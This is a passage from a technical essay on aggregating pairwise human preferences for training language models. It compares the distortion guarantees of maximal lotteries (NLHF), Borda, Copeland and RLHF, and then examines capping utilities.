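If d is positive, the left side is at most 2.5u(x) − 2.5u(y). If d is negative, it is at most 0.5u(x) − 0.5u(y). Neither bound exceeds the right side. Exchanging x and y gives the matching lower limit, 0.5u(x) − 2.5u(y).

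Because the right side is linear, the inequality survives averaging over everyone. On the left we get x's win rate over y, minus one half. On the right, average utilities replace individual ones. If x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the left side is at least zero, so

0 ≤ 2.5 × (average utility of x) − 0.5 × (average utility of y).

The average utility of y is therefore at most five times that of x. So an option that wins at least half of its comparisons against each other option has at least a fifth of the highest average utility, however people's preferences vary.

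The construction reaches this limit of 2.5/0.5. The majority's preferences of 0.01 fall where the curve follows the steep tangent, and the minority's preference of 1 falls at the far end of the shallow chord. No analysis of win rates could improve the guarantee, because the population with 4.76% strong supporters is possible and produces even win rates. If the curve were straight, the tangent and the chord would have the same slope and their ratio would be 1. At β = 1 the slopes are nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.231.

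The lemma doesn't determine which option to choose when majorities form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. A maximal lottery, a random choice that wins at least half the time on average against any alternative, handles this case and achieves the best possible guarantee.

### When each person answers more than once

Two answers from the same person contain information that two answers from different people don't. In the population with β = 10, suppose each person compares one option with two others, answering independently each time. Option a wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time, because its few supporters almost always pick it twice, while any other option wins both 25% of the time. With about 11,000 people, this difference would be three times its standard error, and an analyst could identify a even though its win rates are exactly one half.

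Collecting more comparisons from each person would not help most rules. Call an option a Condorcet loser if it loses the majority vote against every other option. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to two or more comparisons per person for any rule that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m. Maximal lotteries meet this condition, and so does choosing by average win rate.

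To prove this, they make the other options slightly more attractive. If the majority value them at 0.0101 instead of 0.01, option a loses every contest by about 50.02% to 49.98%. It still has about 4.9 times the average utility of the others, but it is now a Condorcet loser. Additional answers therefore help only if a rule keeps track of who gave them and can pick an option that loses every majority vote. Gölz and colleagues call such a rule "arguably unnatural". But picking a is the right decision for someone who wants to maximise average utility, so the objection is to that aim.

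Two answers per person can be enough under further assumptions about people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that when utilities depend on known features of the options, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of voter types under mild conditions. In a similar setting, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) examines which moments of that distribution, such as its mean and spread, pairwise answers can determine. Aiyer and Shao prove that without such assumptions, the number of answers needed from each person depends on how close the options' average utilities are.

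### Different rankings, identical comparisons

Pooling also loses information that has nothing to do with the shape of the logistic curve. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six language models, a to f, and users who never make mistakes. In one population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The other population consists of ten equally large groups with these rankings, best model first:

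abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb.

In both populations, exactly 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each pair. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

Suppose each user tries the top three models to find one they like. In the population with ten groups, every user's favourite is a, b or c. In the population with two opposed groups, 40% of users like f best, and the top three are the models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a ranking unfair to such a group if more than 1/k of users prefer some excluded model to all of the top k. This ranking fails that test because 40% is more than one third. The researchers also found, using data from Chatbot Arena, that Bradley–Terry rankings can fail it in practice.

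Each model has the same average position in both populations. Model f, for example, comes fourth on average in both, although everyone ranks it fourth in one, while 40% rank it first and 60% rank it last in the other. Pairwise win rates always determine average positions, because a model's position in a person's ranking is one plus the number of models that person ranks above it. If utility fell by the same amount with each place in a person's ranking, win rates would therefore determine average utilities too. But if a user's favourite model has a utility of 1 for them and every other model has 0, f's average utility is 0 in one population and 0.4 in the other.

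Separate comparisons don't show which preferences go together. In the population with two opposed groups, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, so 60% of users hold both preferences. In the population with ten groups, only 30% do. Asking each user both questions would distinguish the two populations.

The same omission matters to people who care about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first option. One comparison per person can't reveal this difference, because each option wins half the time, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

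### How typical is the worst case?

One could reply that nobody has shown that real populations resemble the one in the proof. The bound is also fairly small for moderate β. Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick their least preferred option over their most preferred one 1% of the time. This gives β = log 99, about 4.6, and a bound of 2.34, which they call a "quite reasonable worst-case guarantee".

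That estimate of β depends on why people make the 1% of surprising choices. If some are slips that would happen however large the difference in utility was, less of the noise reflects utility and β is larger. β also depends on the options. It might be small when people choose between two similar chatbot answers, but adding an answer that saves someone's life would widen the range of utilities and raise β.

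The loss disappears if everyone has the same favourite, because that option wins a majority against every other option and also maximises average utility. Brodkey and colleagues extend this to approximate agreement. Suppose people would get an average utility of 0.60 if each received their own favourite, and the best single option gives 0.58. At β = 10, any choice that wins at least half its comparisons against every alternative then has an average utility of at least 0.58 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.50, where 0.02 is the gap between the two averages and 4 is the worst-case factor of 5, minus 1.

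Disagreement isn't a problem when the differences d are symmetric around their mean, because the option with the higher average utility then always wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. Both the town example and the proof rely on skewed populations, where a few people strongly prefer one option and many others slightly prefer the other. Whether the bound matters in practice therefore depends largely on how common that pattern is. It could easily arise when a feature is essential to a small group, such as people with a particular disability, and mildly annoying to everyone else.

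Theorists have also studied randomly generated populations instead of the worst one. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) considers voters who submit rankings and defines average distortion as the ratio of the best option's expected total utility to the winner's. Even this average can grow in proportion to the number of options under any voting rule, so picking an option at random is almost as good as any other method. Rare, large utilities can produce this result. For example, each voter might value each option at 1 with a minuscule probability and at 0 otherwise. In most elections where anything is at stake, one voter cares about one option, and the rankings of thousands of indifferent voters outweigh that voter's.

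*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) also draws utilities at random but averages the inverse ratio, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is worst. It looks for the rule that does best on average given the rankings. Both papers concern rankings without Bradley–Terry noise, so their figures don't carry over directly. But they show that replacing the worst case with an average requires an assumption about how often very large utilities occur, which comparisons measure badly.

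Brodkey and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement. They took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treated the ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. At β = 4, they tested Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims for a maximal lottery. They computed its distortion for six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population. Distortion in the worst group averaged 1.27, so average distortion for the whole population was no higher. In a second study, a language model playing 16 different characters rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the worst-group average was 1.32.

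Both figures are well below the bound of 2.07 for β = 4, but that bound assumes many options. With four options, the construction from the proof gives a ratio of only 1.64. The researchers also required every method, and the ideal choice they compared it with, to stay fairly close to picking at random, which limits how large the ratio can become. Finally, a rating scale has a highest score, so someone who found one coffee a hundred times better than the rest could only give it top marks. These data therefore could not have contained the very large utilities that make the bound severe.

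## The view that win rates should replace utilities

If we can't tell from comparisons how large a utility is, one response is to stop estimating utilities and judge options by how often they win. The argument is that we can measure any win rate accurately with enough comparisons, but to turn win rates into utilities we must also assume that the logistic curve is right and that one set of utilities describes everyone. These assumptions restrict what the win rates can be. If x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires x to beat z 78% of the time, while a method that uses win rates directly can accept any figure.

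Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, support this view with a theorem. They ask how to score a language model by comparing its answers with an opponent's, and they impose two conditions:

- If the model and the opponent each always give the same answer, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer.
- If a model gives one kind of answer 30% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, its score must be the average of the scores for each kind, weighted 30 to 70. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

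The only scores that meet both conditions are those that apply some increasing function h to each win probability and average the results. If h leaves the probabilities unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h converts them to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is the average reward, up to a constant. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out counting large utilities in full.

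### Fitted scores follow average win rates

Even a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by how often they win. Suppose people compare every pair of options equally often, and we know each win rate P(x, z) exactly. We fit a score r(x) for each option, with no constraint linking the scores. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

Σ P(x, z) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(z)), summing over all options z other than x.

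If we count a comparison of x with itself as half a win, both sides grow by ½. Dividing by the number of options then gives

average win rate of x = F(r(x)), where F(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all options z.

The function F is the same for every option and increases with t, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score.

The proof works for any win rates for which finite scores exist, whether or not they come from a Bradley–Terry model, so it also applies when people differ. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to Zermelo's 1929 paper. If some options appear more often than others, but independently of their opponents, the result still holds with each opponent weighted by how often it appears.

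The result can fail for a neural network, because changing the network to raise one answer's score also changes the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which everyone prefers one answer to another, but the fitted reward ranks the less preferred answer higher.

### Three ways to choose from win rates

Borda's rule, named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, picks the option with the highest average win rate. Copeland's rule counts how many opponents an option beats by majority, ignoring the margins. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that its average win rate against any opponent is at least 50%.

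*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to nothing. To separate all three rules, suppose one of blue's supporters switches to green, blue, red. Blue still beats red with 60% of the vote, but red now beats green with 80% and green beats blue with 60%.

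| Rule | Original rankings | After one person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (average win rate) | Red 70%, blue 60%, green 20%: picks red | Red 60%, blue 50%, green 40%: picks red |
| Copeland (majorities won) | Blue 2, red 1, green 0: picks blue | One each: a tie |
| Maximal lottery | Always blue | Blue 60%, red 20%, green 20% |

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majorities form a cycle whenever no option beats all the others. In a three-option cycle, each option's chance in the maximal lottery is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Blue gets the largest chance because red beats green by 60 percentage points, while the other two margins are 20 points. The lottery wins exactly half the time against each colour.

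Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider Borda's original choice of red a failure because most people's favourite is blue. Borda would also pick blue if green were removed, so adding an option that everyone ranks below red changes the winner. Red may still have the higher average utility if blue's supporters like red almost as much and the other two people hate blue, but we can't tell from the rankings whether that is the case.

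Developers can end up using Copeland's rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace people's votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so averaging an option's win rates amounts to counting its majority wins. According to a related result by Xiao and colleagues, cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF selects an option that beats all the others whenever one exists.

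### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the maximal lottery to a language model's answers. A language model already chooses answers at random, so developers can train its probabilities towards those of the lottery. They fit a preference model that predicts how often people prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a model that no alternative would beat more than half the time. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

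Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF without the penalty yields a maximal lottery. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero show in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) that NLHF with the penalty approaches a maximal lottery as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Maximal lotteries can respond to win rates in the wrong direction. If red beat green only 70% of the time instead of 80%, red's chance in the lottery would rise from 20% to 25%. The weaker margin reduces blue's share, and red gets part of the difference. Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF avoids such reversals if the penalty's weight is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 when everyone ranks all the answers. The original NLHF paper reports experimental results at a weight of 0.008.

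Holliday and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 1,399 sets of rankings from OpenAI's CoVal dataset. In each set, about 17 people ranked four answers. They calculated the results at a weight of 0.01. In one case, one person moved an answer up their ranking and its probability fell from 59% to 45%. Among the sets in which one person could noticeably change the result, about 5% contained such a reversal.

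A good objective may also be hard to train for. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly optimise some form of win rate, which they say include RLHF and NLHF, performed worse than theory suggests. How well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### Why maximal lotteries match the lower bound

Gölz and colleagues give a short proof that maximal lotteries match the lower bound on distortion, which is about β/2 when β is large.

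Suppose two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and people compare the two. The rules of this game treat the players identically, so neither can have an advantage. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy, called a maximal lottery, that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. It therefore does so even against the option with the highest average utility, though nobody knows which option that is.

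The linearization lemma implies that, at β = 10, an option that wins at least half its comparisons with another has at least a fifth of the other's average utility. The lemma is linear in average utilities, so it also applies to the lottery, which therefore has at least a fifth of the best option's average utility. The same argument gives exactly the lower bound at every other β. The rule doesn't use β, so whoever runs it doesn't need to know how noisy people's choices are.

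The same proof works when the language model must stay close to its starting point. Both players in the game can then choose only models that meet this limit, and the lottery wins at least half the time against the best of them.

### The bounds for Borda and Copeland

Gölz and colleagues had to apply the lemma twice for Borda, so their upper bound is the square of the one for maximal lotteries. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) reduce the Borda bound to twice the bound for maximal lotteries and prove the same result for Copeland.

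| β | Maximal lottery | Borda, Gölz and colleagues | Borda and Copeland, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 | 20.0 |

The newer bound is better only when β is above about 3.8. For large β it is nearly exact, because both rules can have a distortion close to β.

The proof for Copeland shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose Copeland picks w, but b has the highest average utility. If w loses to b, some third option y must lose to w but beat b, since otherwise b would have won more majorities than w. At β = 10, applying the lemma to w against y and to y against b gives a factor of 5 × 5 = 25.

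Alipour and Goyal instead compare how w and b do against y. As a baseline, they use the win rate against y of an option with zero utility for everyone. The win rate of w exceeds this baseline by at most 2.5 times w's average utility. The win rate of b exceeds it by at least 0.5 times the difference between b's and y's average utilities. Since w does at least as well against y as b does,

2.5 × (average utility of w) ≥ 0.5 × (average utility of b − average utility of y).

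If y's average utility is less than half of b's, the right side is more than a quarter of b's average utility, so b's average utility is less than ten times w's. If y's average utility is at least half of b's, the original lemma implies that it is at most five times w's, so b's average utility is at most ten times w's.

The following population, based on their construction, shows how Copeland can do badly at β = 10.

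| Share of people | Utility of b | Utility of y | Utility of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 91.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | **0.075** | **0.047** | **0.0095** |

Here w beats y and y beats b, each in 50.03% of comparisons, while b beats w in 52.2%. Each option wins one majority, so Copeland's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Picking w gives about an eighth of the best average utility. The maximal lottery picks y about 97% of the time, because the margin between the other two options is by far the largest. The lottery's average utility is also 0.047, so it loses only a factor of 1.6. Borda happens to choose b.

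Alipour and Goyal also show that a rule must randomise or use exact margins to match the maximal lottery. Any rule that doesn't randomise and rounds the margins to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. They leave open how well a rule can do with exact margins but without randomising. Counting only people's first choices is much worse, because many similar good options can split the vote and let an unpopular one win. Its distortion is at least roughly half the smaller of e^β and the number of options.

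### When the training data and the starting model differ

The linear bound for Borda applies when the final choice can be any option. In RLHF, the language model must stay close to its starting point, which may prevent it from choosing the option with the highest average win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Suppose β = 10 and the possible answers are a, c and d. Of every 1,000 people, 999 assign a utility of 1 to c, 0.1 to a and 0 to d. The remaining person assigns 1 to d and 0 to the others. Answer a therefore has about 100 times the average utility of d, and it wins 73% of their comparisons.

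Option a wins only 0.06% of its comparisons with c, while d wins 0.10% because of its rare supporters. If c appears in the data more than about 1,100 times as often as either of the others, this small difference outweighs the direct comparisons between a and d, and the fitted reward ranks d above a.

This matters only if the language model can't freely give answer c. Suppose the starting model gives a and d half the time each and almost never gives c. The trained model has to stay close to the starting model, so it can't give c often, and RLHF shifts it towards d and loses a factor of about 100. If only one person in 5,000 favours d, the factor is 500, though c must then be about 21,000 times as common as the others. NLHF chooses a, because its opponent can't give c often either and a usually beats d.

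The example requires training data that differ greatly from the starting model's output. For InstructGPT, people ranked the model's own answers, so the mismatch was probably much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the data and the starting model match. They prove that the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if an option's chance of being compared can depend on its opponent. This concerns them because Chatbot Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

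### Win rates saturate too

The main objection to this view is that a win rate, like the comparisons it summarises, barely distinguishes a small but reliable advantage from an enormous one. Suppose a single judge chooses between two language models. The steady model's answers always have a scaled utility of 4, while the erratic model's have a scaled utility of 100 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The steady model wins 59% of comparisons, so any rule that follows the majority picks it, but the erratic model's average scaled utility is 40, ten times as high. If the erratic model's good answers were worth a million instead of 100, the steady model's win rate would still be 59%.

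Zhang and Ranganath's theorem doesn't settle whether win rates should replace utilities, because the result depends on h. With log-odds as h and a worthless answer as the opponent, the steady model scores 4 and the erratic model 40. But computing these scores requires estimating log-odds of 100 from comparisons that the better answer almost never loses. Also, when people differ, the log-odds of their pooled win rate do not equal the average difference in their scaled utilities.

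Supporters of win rates can reply that the same data can't justify a better guarantee. If the erratic model's good answers were worth 8 instead of 100, the steady model would win 60% of comparisons instead of 59%, and would also have the higher average utility, 4 against 3.2. Someone who prefers the erratic model therefore needs evidence that its good answers are worth far more than 8, and these comparisons provide almost none. More generally, the lower bound shows that with one comparison per person, any rule that beats the maximal lottery's guarantee in some populations must do no better than that guarantee in others.

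The reply is weaker when better data are available, such as comparisons with answers of intermediate quality or several answers from each person. Even where no rule can guarantee more than a maximal lottery, the guarantee shrinks as the range of utilities grows. At β = 100, it is only a fiftieth of the best possible average utility.

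## The view that utility should count only up to a cap

The maximal lottery's guarantee is so weak at large β because distortion counts every utility in full, including the part that hardly affects any comparison. One response is to keep the comparisons and the lottery but change how we judge the result. Choose a threshold c, called the cap, and define an option's effective utility to a person as

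effective utility = min(u, c).

Here u is never negative, and zero has a stated meaning, such as the utility of an answer that doesn't help the person at all. With a cap of c = 0.4, options with utilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 have effective utilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. An option's capped average is its mean effective utility over the population. If a language model samples its answer at random, we cap the utility of each possible answer before averaging.

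### Why stop counting?

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound uses a population in which β = 10 and, in every comparison, each of the two options is chosen half the time. Option a is worth 1 to 4.76% of people. The rest value it at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Suppose a's supporters valued it at 100 instead of 1.

| Value of a to its supporters | How we count | Average for a | Average for each other option | Ratio |
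|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In full | 0.0476 | 0.0095 | 5 |
| 1 | Up to 0.4 | 0.0190 | 0.0095 | 2 |
| 100 | In full | 4.76 | 0.0095 | 500 |
| 100 | Up to 0.4 | 0.0190 | 0.0095 | 2 |

The change from 1 to 100 raises a's win rate by about two comparisons in a million. Detecting this difference reliably would take almost 500 billion comparisons, and a very slightly larger group of supporters would produce the same difference. Any method given only ordinary amounts of this data must therefore find a about equally often in both cases. But if it picks another option, the full ratio is 100 times worse in the second case.

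The argument for a cap is that we shouldn't judge a method on differences its data can't show. The full ratio of 500 mostly measures how much a's supporters care, which the choice of method can't change. The capped ratio of 2 measures a loss at a scale that comparisons can partly detect.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem with survival times. A trial that follows patients for two years can't show how much longer the survivors live. Many trials therefore report the restricted mean survival time, which *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* defines as the mean of min(T, τ), where T is the survival time and τ is a cut-off such as two years. *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times* explains that incomplete follow-up usually makes the full mean impossible to estimate, and that the restricted mean disregards everything after τ.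 A patient who dies the day after the cut-off counts the same as one who lives another 30 years, because the trial couldn't measure those years, not because they are worthless. Survival times are easier to cap than utilities, however, because they have a known zero and the same unit for everyone.

Voting theory gives an example of what happens without a cap. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) considers voters who report only which thresholds their utility for each candidate passes. For a committee of fixed size, the best possible distortion of a randomised rule grows in proportion to m^(1/(t+1)), where m is the number of candidates and t the number of thresholds. With 10,000 candidates, that factor is 100 for one threshold and 10 for three. The proof assigns different utilities to candidates in the same band between two thresholds, and the ballots don't show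 the difference. A score that ignored differences within a band would not penalise a rule for missing them.

### Capping and rescaling

Theorists also often limit utilities by assuming that they lie in a fixed range. Gölz and colleagues, and Alipour and Goyal, assume that nobody's utility exceeds 1. A stronger assumption, common in earlier work, is that each person's best option is worth exactly 1 and their worst exactly 0.

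*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives several reasons for normalizing utilities. Normalization stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities, and there is little hope of a reasonable welfare guarantee when utilities are unbounded. A cap also limits how much any one person can add to the total. Exaggerated reports are less of a concern with pairwise comparisons, though, because people don't report a number.

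Rescaling changes weak preferences as well as strong ones. In the population above, stretching everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would turn the majority's 0.01 into 1. Option a would then average 0.048 and every other option 0.952, so the best option would become the worst. A cap of 0.4 doesn't change the majority's 0.01, and option a still has the highest average.

### Choosing the cap

A natural place for the cap is the utility at which an option almost always beats one worth 0. If we want it to win with probability q, the Bradley–Terry model gives

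c = log(q/(1 − q))/β.

| Chance of beating an option worth 0 | Cap | Cap at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94/β | 0.29 |
| 98.2% | 4/β | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.6/β | 0.46 |

None of these figures is uniquely correct. At 95%, an option at the cap still loses to a worthless one in 1 of 20 comparisons, so we can measure utilities somewhat above the cap with a few hundred comparisons.

The cap could instead depend on the number of comparisons. Suppose a judge compares an option n times with one worth 0, and the option has a 3/n chance of losing each time. It wins all n comparisons with probability (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 5%. A less valuable option would be even less likely to win them all. An undefeated option therefore probably has a utility of at least log(n/3)/β, but the comparisons don't establish an upper limit. A cap at log(n/3)/β would be about 3.5/β for 100 comparisons and 5.8/β for 1,000.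 Each tenfold increase in n raises it by about 2.3/β.

Aiyer and Shao use an estimator with a similar built-in limit. When one person compares the same pair n times and the first option wins W times, their estimate of the scaled gap is H(W) − H(n − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. The largest possible estimate is H(n), which is 5.2 for 100 comparisons and 7.5 for 1,000.

Raising the cap c as the number of answers grows makes sense for a single judge, or for people who each answer many times. If each person answers only once, extra answers reveal little more about how strongly anyone feels, so there is less reason to raise c.

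Choosing the cap after seeing the results is also risky, because a developer could pick one that makes a favoured method look good. For survival analysis, *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a proof that the usual normal approximation still holds under mild conditions when the cut-off depends on the data. But that proof concerns the accuracy of an estimate, and it would not prevent someone from choosing a flattering cap.

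All these caps are inversely proportional to β, so they fall when people choose more carefully and β rises. A cap of 4/β, for example, is 0.4 at β = 10 but only 0.04 at β = 100. Oddly, we would then count less of each large utility because people had become better judges. Fixing c in units of utility avoids this, but then the guarantee in the next part weakens as β grows.

### A guarantee for any β

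If utilities are capped at 4/β, a maximal lottery achieves at least 1/2.07, or about 48%, of the highest possible average capped utility, however large β or the utilities are. We derive this by extending a linear inequality that Gölz and colleagues prove for utilities between 0 and 1.

Let p be the probability that one person picks x over y. The extended inequality is

p − ½ ≤ (β/4) · min(u(x), c) − 0.1205β · min(u(y), c), where c = 4/β.

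In scaled units, the tangent from the original proof has slope 0.25, and a chord ending at a gap of 4 has slope (0.982 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1205. Writing X = βu(x) and Y = βu(y), we need to show that

σ(X − Y) − ½ ≤ 0.25 · min(X, 4) − 0.1205 · min(Y, 4)

for all X and Y that are zero or more. There are three cases.

- **Neither X nor Y exceeds 4.** The cap has no effect, and this is the original inequality for β = 4, with X/4 and Y/4 as the utilities.
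- **X exceeds 4.** The first term on the right is 1, and the second subtracts at most 0.482. The right side is therefore at least 0.518. The left side is always below 0.5.
- **Only Y exceeds 4.** Lowering Y to exactly 4 doesn't change the right side, but it makes x more likely to win and so increases the left side. The inequality holds at Y = 4 by the first case, so it also holds for the original Y.

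Averaging over everyone turns p into x's win rate and the effective utilities into capped averages. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any option, including the one with the highest capped average. For the lottery against that option, then,

0 ≤ (β/4) × (lottery's capped average) − 0.1205β × (best capped average).

The best capped average is therefore at most 0.25/0.1205 = 2.07 times the lottery's. The cap appears only in the score, so the lottery is unchanged. Like the argument for the uncapped guarantee, this one still works when a language model must stay close to its starting point.

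If each person makes one comparison, no other rule can guarantee a better ratio at this cap when there are many options. In some populations, nobody has a utility above 4/β, so the cap has no effect. The lower bound for every rule is already 2.07 in those populations.

The same calculation gives a guarantee for other caps.

| Chance that an option at the cap beats one worth 0 | Cap | Largest ratio for a maximal lottery |
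|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20/β | 2.25 |
| 95% | 2.94/β | 2.11 |
| 98.2% | 4/β | 2.07 |
| 99% | 4.60/β | 2.34 |
| 99.9% | 6.91/β | 3.46 |
| 99.995% | 10/β | 5.00 |

Raising the cap above 4/β weakens the guarantee because a longer chord has a shallower slope. Lowering it far below 4/β also weakens the guarantee, because two options that are both counted at the cap can then have very different win rates. At the 95% cap, suppose 47.4% of people value x enormously and y exactly at the cap, while the other 52.6% value y at the cap and x at 0. The first group always picks x and the second picks it 5% of the time, so the vote is even. But y's average capped utility is the full cap, c, while x's is 0.474c, so y's is 2.11 times as large. The worst-case ratio is smallest, about 2.04, at a cap of 3.92/β.

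The lottery doesn't depend on the cap, so the same lottery satisfies every row of the table, and a smaller ratio in one row doesn't mean the lottery is better. At β = 100, it still guarantees only a fiftieth of the best full average. The capped guarantee is 48% because, under the cap, an option worth 0.04 counts as much as an option worth 1.

### Where is zero?

Pairwise comparisons don't show where zero utility lies, and this matters more with a cap. Moving everyone's zero by the same amount never changes the order of the uncapped averages, but it can reverse the order of the capped ones.

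In the earlier population with β = 10, adding 0.3 to everyone's utility for every option leaves all the comparisons unchanged but, with the cap still at 0.4, moves a from best to worst by capped average. For a's supporters, a is now worth 0.4 after capping and the other options 0.3, so a's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. The majority still value the other options 0.01 more than a. The capped average is now 0.3048 for a and 0.3095 for each of the others. If we added 0.4 or more, every option would reach the cap for everyone and all of them would tie.

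Setting zero at each person's worst option makes every utility nonnegative, but adding one terrible option would then raise the utilities of all the others. If everyone considered it worse than every other option by more than 4/β, the others would all reach the cap, and choosing any of them would earn a perfect score.

A real reference option, such as giving no answer, has a clearer meaning, and people can compare other answers with it. But some answers are worse than no answer, and the proof doesn't allow negative utilities. Counting negative utilities as zero doesn't help. Suppose 49.1% of people find y very harmful, the rest value it at the cap of 4/β, and everyone finds x useless. The vote between x and y is even, but x's capped average is zero and y's is positive, so the ratio of y's average to x's is infinite.

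Brodkey and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof about people who nearly agree by measuring down from each person's favourite option instead of up from zero. An option's shortfall is the favourite's utility minus its own, so it is never negative, and adding a constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change it. They use shortfalls in place of utilities in the linear inequality, and we can do the same with the capped version. If we count each shortfall only up to 4/β, the lottery's average shortfall is at most 2.07 times the smallest average shortfall of any option.

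This removes the arbitrary zero, but the result depends on which options are available. Adding an option that many people love increases their shortfall for every other option. Also, a disastrous answer counts as no worse than one that falls 4/β short of a person's favourite.

### Needs above the cap

A cap leaves out real differences in how much people need something. Suppose a video service is deciding whether to show captions. Captions are worth 100 to the 4.76% of viewers who can't follow the videos without them. Everyone else finds captions slightly distracting and values a clear picture at 0.03. At β = 10, captions win 45% of comparisons, so a maximal lottery between the two options always picks the clear picture.

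| | Captions | Clear picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full average | 4.76 | 0.029 |
| Capped average (c = 0.4) | 0.019 | 0.029 |

Captions are 167 times better than the clear picture when utility is counted in full, but the clear picture is better when utility is counted only up to the cap, so the lottery gets a perfect capped score. A service that used only that score would find no problem and have no reason to ask viewers how much captions matter to them.

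A defender of the cap can reply that the comparisons would have been almost the same if captions were worth 1 to those viewers, so the lottery isn't the problem. That defends the method but doesn't justify the decision, because the service may know from other sources, such as complaints from deaf viewers, that the need is great. A cap based on what comparisons can show gives no reason to ignore that evidence.

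A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, cited in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), also provides a general argument for counting utilities in full. It assumes that individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility when they choose between gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society must then rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't explain how to put different people's utilities in a common unit, but once we have done so, capping them would contradict its conclusion.

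A cap can even go against a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone has the same utilities and β = 10. One language model always gives an answer worth 0.4, while another gives an answer worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Everyone prefers the second model because its expected utility is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the first. It also wins 50.8% of comparisons. But a cap of 0.4 lowers its average utility to 0.2, half that of the first model.

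The same thing happens in the earlier choice between a steady model, whose answers have a scaled utility of 4, and an erratic one, whose answers are excellent 40% of the time and worthless otherwise. With a scaled cap of 4, the steady model scores 4 and the erratic one 1.6, whether its excellent answers have a scaled utility of 8, 100 or a million. These scores are reasonable for judging whether a method made good use of the comparisons, but they are a poor guide to which model to use if we have other evidence about how good the excellent answers are.

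### Capping differences instead of levels

A cap of 4/β also removes some differences that are clear from comparisons. Options A and B, with scaled utilities of 6 and 10, both have a scaled effective utility of 4, yet the judge prefers B in 98.2% of comparisons between them. Under this cap, a method that always picked A would get a perfect score even if the judge had compared A with B a thousand times. Here the cap conflicts with the argument for having one, because the data distinguish the two options.

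Raising the cap to 10/β would separate A from B, but it would weaken the guarantee to a factor of 5. It still wouldn't separate two options whose scaled utilities are 14 and 18.

A better reply is to cap the differences between options instead of their levels. For each person, we count one option's lead over another only up to 4/β. In scaled utility, B's lead over A stays at 4, and its lead over a worthless option falls from 10 to 4. The choice of zero point no longer matters, because adding a constant to a person's utilities leaves every lead unchanged.

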